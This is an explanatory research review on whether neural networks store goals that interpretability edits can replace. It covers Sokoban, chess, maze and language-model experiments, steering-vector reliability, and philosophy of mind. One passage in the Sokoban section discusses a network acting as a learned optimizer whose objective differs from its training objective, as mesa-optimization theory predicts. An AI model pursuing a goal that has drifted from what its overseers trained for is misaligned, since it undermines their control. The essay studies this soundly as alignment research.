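In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the network choose a 13-square route over a 7-square one. Before the first move, they wrote both routes into its activations, stopping each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which had the stronger activation when it connected. When they stopped the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. The network seems to take whichever route connects first, which is normally the shortest because paths grow one square at a time.

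### Why a new route isn't a new target

None of these edits moved the boxes' targets, and a box that took a longer route still ended up on a target. The experiments show that the network acts on its plan, but not that anyone can change the plan's goal.

Suppose engineers wanted the agent to leave a box on an ordinary floor square. If they could edit only the route, they would have to find a path to that square that avoids the walls and leaves room for the agent to stand behind the box at every turn. They would have to repeat this for each level, and again if a wall appeared halfway through. The engineers would be doing the planning, as they were with agent A. If they could edit the target instead, they would only need to mark the square, and the network would find the path.

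A new route also has to compete with the paths that the network keeps growing back from the old target as long as it registers that target. This may be why Bush and colleagues repeated their "never" patterns at every step. Replacing the target would have removed what leads the network back to the short route.

Replacing the target in this network would probably take more than one change. Eight channels mainly mark where the targets are, but the filters that start paths at the targets read the picture directly. Marking a false target in those eight channels might do nothing, or it might just stop a passing path, since some of the channels help mark where a path should end. An experimenter might also have to start a path beside the false target and erase the paths from the real targets.

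If that worked, the network would probably pursue the false target competently. It forms sensible plans in levels with five or six boxes, although it trained on levels with four, and even in levels that don't contain the agent. But the edit would be open to the same objection as the edit to channel 55, that it only makes the network register a target where there is none. The rule that boxes belong on targets is in the filter weights. To make the agent line the boxes up along a wall, or keep them off the targets, engineers would have to change that rule, and the mechanism that grows paths between boxes and targets might not help much with the new goal.

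Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that there are learned optimizers that act in an environment. They compare the path activations to an internal scale of value, because targets strengthen the activations and obstacles weaken them. This scale differs from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, because the activations don't weaken on longer routes. If the researchers are right, the network is a learned optimizer whose objective differs slightly from the training objective, as Hubinger and colleagues predicted. But it handles only one kind of goal, even across many arrangements of boxes, walls and targets, so it isn't the general-purpose search that Wentworth's proposal needs.

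Researchers can change how far ahead the network plans without changing its goal. Planned paths fade as they get longer, and the network fails on winding levels larger than 15 by 15. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, it could solve such levels up to 25 by 25. Larger factors sometimes left it stuck on a bad path. The result gives some support to the idea that goals and skills are distinct, but it only shows that a skill can change while the goal stays the same, not the reverse.

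Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more ordinary Sokoban network, a deep convolutional network that doesn't repeat its layers. This is some reason to doubt Turner's view that such a design practically rules out search in the maze agent, although nobody has looked for a similar plan there.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. The full engine uses a search algorithm written by programmers, but its policy network can also choose a move in a single forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies this network alone. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can change the information stored about one square.

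The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In a typical puzzle, the player gives up a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player wins with the next move, the third in the sequence. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that spoiled the solution, ran the network on the changed board, and copied its activations for a single square into a run on the original board.

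The copied activations had an unusually large effect when they came from the square where the third move would land. At one layer, they lowered the log odds of the correct first move, log(P/(1 − P)), by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the square the researchers had changed and the one where the first move lands, the next most influential square lowered the log odds by 0.55. So the network's choice of a first move depends on information about a move it would make later. In over a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 when the researchers cut a single link in one attention head, the link that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's.

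These edits damaged a plan without putting another in its place. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, came closer to redirecting the network. Cruz found traces of the fifth and even the seventh move, though much fainter. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines of play. Disrupting the square where the third move of one line would land often made the network more likely to start the other line. But the network already represented both lines, and both were ways to win, so the disruption didn't give it a new goal.

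A network may also find a plan and not act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the network ended up choosing another move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The network solved 23,601 puzzles of the same type.

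When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the 2024 study's tests on the forgotten puzzles, the network still represented the later moves and they still affected its output, so the errors didn't come from a failure to look ahead. But 87.3% of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Its late layers seem to favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these puzzles. The training method wasn't the cause, because its search put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move when run on these positions. The network would have learned to play that move if such positions had come up in training.

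To test this explanation, the researchers calculated a change to the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it at a late layer. This change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%.

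Unlike the other chess edits, this one doesn't refer to any square or move. The same change worked in thousands of positions, and the network found the particular sacrifice each position needed. Of the edits in these studies of Leela, it comes closest to changing what a network favours. But it changed how cautiously the network played, and the goal was still to win.

The forgotten puzzles are a problem for Wentworth's proposal. Engineers could find Leela's look-ahead, point it at a new goal and get the right plan, but the last layers could still replace that plan with a move that suits ordinary chess. Engineers would have to check that the output follows the search, and possibly retrain or suppress whatever competes with it. Shah expected something like this when he suggested that search would play a minor part in systems closely tuned to their training, although Leela does act on its look-ahead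 in most of the puzzles.

### Mazes written as text

Researchers can change the behaviour of maze-solving transformers by editing their internal representation of the maze. In an early study, Ivanitskiy and colleagues used linear probes to look for the maze's layout inside such a network, but they couldn't find a representation that changed its behaviour when edited. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find one that did.

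The two networks read a maze as text. The text lists the pairs of directly connected squares in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, then gives the start and the target. The network writes the path one square at a time. One solved 96.6% of its mazes and the other 94.3%. In the first layer of each network, some attention heads gather information about both squares of a pair at the semicolon that follows it, so later layers can find the whole connection in one place.

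The autoencoders revealed a possible reason the earlier edits failed. In one of the networks, each connection corresponds to two features, one specific to that connection and one that appears at semicolons in general. A probe finds a single direction, and an edit along it would disturb both features.

Spies and colleagues switched single connections on or off, using 200 mazes for each connection, and the network could then write a path as if it were in a different maze. Switching a connection on worked better than switching one off, perhaps partly because the mazes contain no loops. If an edit removes a connection on the route, the network has no other path to the target to write, whereas an added connection can open a shortcut.

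The networks could also handle mazes with more connections than the training mazes had, if the experimenters added the extra connections by editing activations. The networks failed when the experimenters described the same mazes in the text instead, which made the text longer. Evidently, the part that finds the path could handle more connections than the part that reads the maze.

These edits change the network's representation of the maze but not its target. Changing the target requires no interpretability, because anyone can type a different square into the text and the network will usually find a path to it. The target is replaceable because the designers made it an input. The network that fills in dead ends is similar. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes it as technically a learned optimizer, since it can connect any two squares, but one with too narrow a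 range of goals to reveal much about more capable systems. Neither network shows whether training on one fixed goal would produce an internal target that people could replace.

### Goals and planned words in language models

A language model that moves through a grid also gets its goal from the text, but it has to work out where the goal is relative to the agent. Arghal and colleagues, whose agent went after useless keys, tested whether the model represents this. They used probes on its activations to estimate the number of steps to the goal, and the average error was about three steps both before and after the model had reasoned about its next move. They take the results to mean that the reasoning made the model's own estimate more accurate.

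The rough map of the grid that the same researchers decoded would be better to edit than the distance, because the map has a label for the goal. Changing the distance from nine steps to four wouldn't specify which square the agent should go to. Someone could try to move the goal label to another square and see whether the agent plans a path there, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. But the original goal would still be in the text, and the model could read it again at the next step, much as the real cheese kept attracting the mouse.

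The edit that most resembles giving a network a new destination comes from a study of how a model writes poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" and added one for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

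Here the experimenters supplied only the last word of the line, and the model used its ordinary writing ability to build a line ending in a word it wouldn't otherwise have chosen. The experimenters didn't have to know which words would make a sensible line, whereas someone who edits a route in Sokoban has to know which squares lead to the target.

But "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The model had picked "rabbit" to finish a rhyming couplet, and the edit changed that choice but not the reason for it. In Wentworth's terms, the researchers changed the target of an inner call, like the household robot's trip to the shop, but not the target of the outermost call. The request for a poem was still in the text, so the model could return to it after finishing the line.

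## What can a successful or failed edit prove about a stored goal?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the maze network contains "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". Much of their evidence is that the mouse went somewhere else when they changed certain activations. Inferring goal representations from this evidence requires assumptions about why the edits worked and what it means when an edit fails.

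### How much is a success worth?

The edits left the network's weights unchanged, so whatever took the mouse to a new square must already have been in the network. Further training, by contrast, might have given the mouse a new ability. The edits were also specific. Subtracting the cheese vector left the mouse able to find its way, while random numbers destroyed that ability. The experimenters could also often predict where an edit would send the mouse, in too many mazes for luck to explain.

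How far this should move us depends on how likely the same success would be if the network had no stored goal. Bayes' rule puts it this way:

new odds = old odds × P(result | stored goal) / P(result | no stored goal)

The percentages below are invented, but they show how much depends on the kind of edit:

| Edit | Works if there is a stored goal | Works if there isn't | Odds after success | Odds after failure |
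|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crude guess | 10% | 1% | × 10 | × 0.91 |
| A careful edit | 80% | 20% | × 4 | × 0.25 |
| An edit optimized until behaviour changes | 99% | 95% | × 1.04 | × 0.2 |

If a crude edit works, that is strong evidence of a stored goal, but its failure is almost no evidence against one because we expected it to fail. We expect an optimized edit to work, so its failure is strong evidence against a stored goal and its success means almost nothing. Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 is closer to a crude edit, since the experimenters tuned only the size of the activation.

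The formula also shows that a successful edit leaves the odds between two explanations unchanged if both predict it equally well. Holding an ice pack against a thermostat turns the heating on just as surely as turning up the dial, and a person watching only the boiler couldn't tell which had happened. Similarly, an edit may change an input to the machinery that pursues the goal rather than the goal itself. The dispute over whether channel 55 holds a belief or a motivation is therefore hard to settle by counting successful edits.

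### Many edits, one behaviour

Suppose the later layers of a network use two activations only through their sum. An experimenter who needs to raise the sum by 2 can add (2, 0), (0, 2) or (5, −3) to the pair. All three edits work equally well, so the success of one doesn't show that the network itself ever represents anything along that direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general argument. For small edits, a matrix J converts a change in the activations into a change in the output. If some change v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then for any steering vector v

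J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and the two vectors v and v + v₀ can't be told apart by their effects. A large network usually has many such v₀. In tests on two language models and five traits, such as politeness, adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector made a negligible difference. This is a weak test, since a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions would seldom do much anyway.

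Their comparison of two ways of computing a vector is more interesting. For sentiment in one model, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the texts they produced scored about the same. That is striking if both vectors clearly changed the sentiment, but two vectors that had little effect would also produce similar texts.

Shih and colleagues found a clearer case in their state-tracking task, where they already knew which activations the model used as a register. They edited the register to change the model's next answer, and built a function vector to produce the same change. The vector succeeded in 64% of held-out cases, not far below the 80% for editing the register. But at most 13% of the vector, measured by squared length, lay in the register's part of activation space. Someone who saw only the answers might have concluded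 that both edits wrote to the same place.

Shih and colleagues separate such cases by asking what the rest of the network does with the edited value. An edit at the very end of the network shows only that it can change the output. If an earlier edit also changes behaviour, later layers are responding to it. Only their test of whether an edit changes the next move can show that the edited activations act as a stored state, and the register passed that test.

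Their steering vectors for ordinary language tasks did badly on tests like this. In one test, the researchers used a prompt that assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. The unedited models followed the new assignment in 93% and 70% of cases, but the vector's effect didn't switch with the labels. So the vector wasn't making the model pursue the goal "give the correct answer" whichever label the prompt assigned to it. In another test, they added a vector at an early layer and subtracted it a few layers later. If the layers in between had turned it into a lasting task state, the effect should have survived. In all fourteen cases, the effect vanished unless they subtracted the vector late in the network.

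### Routes the network doesn't normally use

An edit can also work by activating parts of the network that are inactive in ordinary use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a network small enough to check by hand. Four input numbers feed three units, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the result is negative. The network answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. There are two natural inputs for each answer.

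To turn B into A, an experimenter takes the average A input minus the average B input, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to each B input:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
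| B, first case, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit works both times. In the second case it works through unit 1, which also detects a real A, but in the first it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Unit 3 adds the first two inputs and subtracts the other two, and the edit has made the fourth input negative, which never happens naturally. An experimenter who checked only the answers would report perfect success and might describe a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

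Such an edit can also have other, hidden effects. Grant and colleagues add a context signal to the network. The edited network then switches to a third answer, "C", at a signal strength that wouldn't have changed the unedited network's answer. An experimenter who never varied the context would miss this.

Edits often push activations outside their natural range. A study of three popular editing methods found this with all three, and it cites experiments by Lindsey and colleagues that multiplied some activations by up to 15. Leaving the natural range can be harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 200 has no effect on them. Whether an unnatural edit is a problem depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude from it.

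The oversized edit to channel 55 in the maze network might activate units that cheese never does. But a hidden route in the toy network only has to produce one answer instead of another, while the edited mouse has to find its way through a new layout of walls in each maze. It would be odd if a route that the network never normally used could do that. The more complicated and appropriate the behaviour, the more likely it is that the edit works through machinery that training built for the purpose.

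Copying activations from another maze avoids extreme values, but it can still create unnatural combinations. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circle. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Mini and colleagues combined channels from two mazes, which may partly explain why the mouse's most likely action changed in 11% of cases even when the cheese was in the same place in both.

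Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by training an editing method to stay close to natural activations. In one large language model, a mild penalty for departing from natural activations brought the edited ones closer to them without reducing accuracy. They caution that this lowers the risk of opening a hidden route but doesn't eliminate it.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

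Researchers often treat a successful edit as confirmation that they have found where something is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with ROME, the method that can make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME's designers had used causal tracing to help choose which layers to edit.

Causal tracing disrupts a model's activations and then restores some of them to locate a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model assigned a probability of 92% to "Seattle". When researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle", this fell to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time to see which ones made "Seattle" likely again. Those layers should be carrying the fact.

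Hase and colleagues ran causal tracing on 652 facts, then used ROME to overwrite each fact at various layers. The tracing results barely predicted how well the edits worked, although they should have if editing works best where a fact is stored. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

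ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer the researchers tried except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than about another 3% of the variation in success. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some happen to do so, and that an edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. A successful edit therefore indicates where someone can change the output, which may not be where causal tracing locates the information.

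Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that the problem is worse. They began with an earlier method for making a language model more truthful. It picks the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, and shifts those activations in the direction associated with true answers. This worked far better than applying the same edit to 16 random heads, and most researchers would have taken this as good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

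The researchers then searched for the best possible edit to each set of heads by training on pairs of true and false answers. With these edits, changing random heads often worked as well as changing the chosen ones, and about as well as retraining throughout the model. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five of the edits worked that well alone. The original difference between chosen and random heads had come from the method of making the edit, which suited heads picked with the same kind of data.

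These optimized edits changed only the chosen heads, but their strength depended on every head in the same layer, so an edit to a random head could have used information about truth from its neighbours. More generally, if an experimenter searches hard enough for an edit that works, the edit itself may supply much of the mechanism, and its success is then weak evidence about what the model contained before.

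This threatens the claims about channel 55 less, because the experimenters searched very little there. The case for that channel also doesn't depend only on edits. Its activations follow the cheese without any intervention, and substituting natural activations into the cheese-tracking channels changes what the mouse does. The warning applies more to the claim that these channels are *the* place where the goal is. An experimenter could train the best possible edit for a channel that doesn't follow the cheese. If that edit steered the mouse as well as edits to channel 55 do, steering would no longer be evidence that channel 55 carries the cheese's position, though the other evidence would remain.

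### What a failure leaves open

A failed edit may have changed one copy of the information and left others alone. Shih and colleagues show that this can hide nearly all of a real effect. They gave a language model ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word, and made a second version of the prompt with the translations shuffled. They then copied the activations at the last position from the correct prompt into the shuffled one. When they did this at one layer and every layer after it, the model preferred the right answer on all 64 test prompts, but copying at that one layer alone had less than 2% of the effect.

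The copied activations were sound, since the model had produced them while doing the task correctly. But the earlier positions still held the shuffled examples, and later layers could read them again. An experimenter who had tried only the single-layer edit might have concluded that the activations had nothing to do with the task. Someone studying a goal would make the same mistake if they overwrote a real copy of the target, saw the agent carry on as before, and concluded that it had no target.

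An edit made in the right place can still fail if it has the wrong format. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour. For each set, they averaged the differences between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. Adding this average made the desired answer more likely overall, but less likely in about a third of cases. The proportion ranged from 3% for the most steerable behaviours to 50% for the least.

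Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. If one example gives a difference of (3, 1) and another gives (−3, 1), for instance, their average is (0, 1), which leaves out most of what distinguished each pair. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

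A failed edit could mislead experimenters studying the maze network. If they averaged cheese vectors over mazes with the cheese in every possible position, they would get a faint signal spread across the whole map. Subtracting it would probably do little, and they might conclude that the network doesn't represent the cheese's location, even though eleven channels track it closely.

Some representations are curved. If a network arranged the hours of the clock around a circle, a straight line from three o'clock to nine would pass through the centre, which doesn't stand for any hour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line steering with a method that follows the curve on which natural activations lie. If the straight edit fails and the curved one works, the straight edit failed because it didn't fit the shape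 of the representation.

An edit can also fail because the experimenter changed information that the network doesn't use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a probe may accurately read information from activations that play no part in producing the output. Changing those activations won't affect the output, but that is evidence only that the network doesn't use them, since it may use a copy of the information stored elsewhere.

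A failed edit is more informative when the experimenter has shown that a suitable edit can work. In the Spanish test, copying at all layers changed the answer, so the failure at one layer shows that the information there wasn't enough by itself.

### Is a goal the sort of thing that has a place?

So far, the argument has assumed that a network either stores its goal somewhere or doesn't. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle would have objected to this assumption. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he imagines a visitor who tours Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The University is the way the buildings and people the visitor has already seen are organized, not another building. Ryle calls the visitor's error a category mistake, and thinks we make one when we treat a person's wants and beliefs as hidden inner items that cause their behaviour. For Ryle,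 calling someone vain describes how they tend to act, much as calling a glass brittle means that it tends to shatter.

On this view, how an agent behaves in many different circumstances after an edit could be evidence that it has a new goal, but not of where that goal is. Similarly, heating glass and cooling it quickly can make it tougher, but this doesn't show that brittleness was an item stored in the glass.

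Ryle's best argument against requiring an inner item is a regress. If acting intelligently always meant consulting an inner instruction first, then consulting it would also have to be done intelligently, which would need another instruction. The same point applies to agent B in the corridor. Its register holds a number, but B has no stored instruction to walk toward that number, because it is built to do so. This shows that an agent can't consist entirely of stored goals, but it doesn't show that there is no register, and B plainly has one.

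Daniel Dennett gives a more troublesome example in "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1978), an essay on Jerry Fodor's theory that we think in an inner language. The designer of a chess program remarked that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. That is useful to an opponent, who can count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet no part of the rival program contains anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency comes from rules about other things.

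Dennett holds that a system has a goal if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that goal. On this view, an edit would count as changing the goal if we could then predict the agent's behaviour across a good range of situations by assuming it had the new goal, however many activations the edit changed.

The chess example shows a gap in the usual inference from a successful edit to a stored goal, because an edit can change a real goal that was never stored. Suppose the program brings its queen out because it gives a high score for mobility. A programmer could lower that score, and the queen would stay at home. The edit would be precise and predictable, work without retraining, and use only values the program could normally have. It would change the program's real goal of bringing its queen out, but the program never stored that goal, and the edited score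 also affects how it uses its bishops and rooks.

The programmer can't go to the same place and write "rook" instead of "queen". This is why one of the five claims in the stored-goal picture, that any target can be written in the same format, matters so much. A single edit that removes or strengthens a tendency is compatible with Dennett's example, but it is much harder to explain a family of edits in which different values systematically produce different targets unless the network contains something it uses as a target.

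In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that inner representations are real, working parts of a system. Roughly, an internal state represents something if the system uses a relation between the two, such as a reliable correlation, to do what evolution or learning has shaped it to do. On this view, an edit would have to provide evidence about the network's normal operation. Replacing activations with natural ones from another maze would be stronger evidence than the oversized edit to channel 55, because the replacement changes the quantity that helped the mouse reach the cheese in training.

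Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draw on this tradition to distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal pattern that carries it, from its content, which is what the representation is about. An edit acts on the vehicle. A resulting change in behaviour shows that the vehicle affects behaviour, but its content may still be in dispute, as it is for channel 55. Williams and colleagues note that believing a house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire, and that researchers have hardly investigated whether networks make this distinction. By Shea's standard, the cheese-tracking channels have a good claim to represent where the cheese is. To show that they also represent a goal, an experimenter would need evidence that they help specify what the agent is trying to bring about.

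The best reply to Dennett and Ryle is that agents can behave alike and still differ in ways that matter. Agents A and B behave alike in the eight-square corridor but differently in a longer one, because B has a part that A lacks. Dennett could answer that the difference shows up in behaviour once we look at enough situations. That is true, but we wouldn't know which situations to try without looking inside the agents.

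Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study organisms as cells or as organs depending on what they want to explain, and researchers might reasonably group a network's activations one way to steer it and another way to understand its mistakes. If so, there may be no single answer to whether a network has a distinct goal representation, though there would still be one to whether researchers can change its target without damaging its skills.

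Abel and Ho focus more on what a goal can combine with than on where it is. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury will train gradually, and if they learn that stretching prevents injuries, they will start to stretch. Abel and Ho don't offer this as a strict definition, but it suggests that an edit which merely attracts an agent to a place is poor evidence of a goal, since a habit can also have a real, causally active trigger. Their best reply to Shea is that being a working part of the agent isn't enough to make something a goal.

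An edit can also fail to change an agent's behavior because it changes the form of a goal but not its meaning. Suppose an agent gives one square a value of 5 and another a value of 2, and heads for the higher. An experimenter doubles both values and adds 10, making them 20 and 14. The agent still goes to the first square because its value is still higher, so the experimenter has only replaced the goal with an equivalent one.

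Those who think agents store goals can reply to Ryle and Dennett that the form of a goal matters, even when behaviour is nearly the same. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" call for nearly the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan from, because choosing one dish is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. Two agents with the same preferences might therefore plan or learn at different speeds if their goals are stored in different forms.

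We could base an experiment on Abel and Ho's example of a rat. In one situation the rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another the same big cheese and a small pink one. If we average its best routes for the two situations, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, whereas if we combine the goals first, it plans a route that collects all three.

An experimenter could edit an agent's activations to mark two places at once. If the agent planned a sensible route through both, and changed the order when a wall made one harder to reach, the marks would be behaving as goals. If it wavered between them or went to a spot close to both, the marks would be acting more like two separate pulls on its movement. The maze mouse would be a poor subject because its episodes always ended at the first cheese, so it never had a reason to visit two places. An agent trained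 to collect several objects in any order would give a fairer test.
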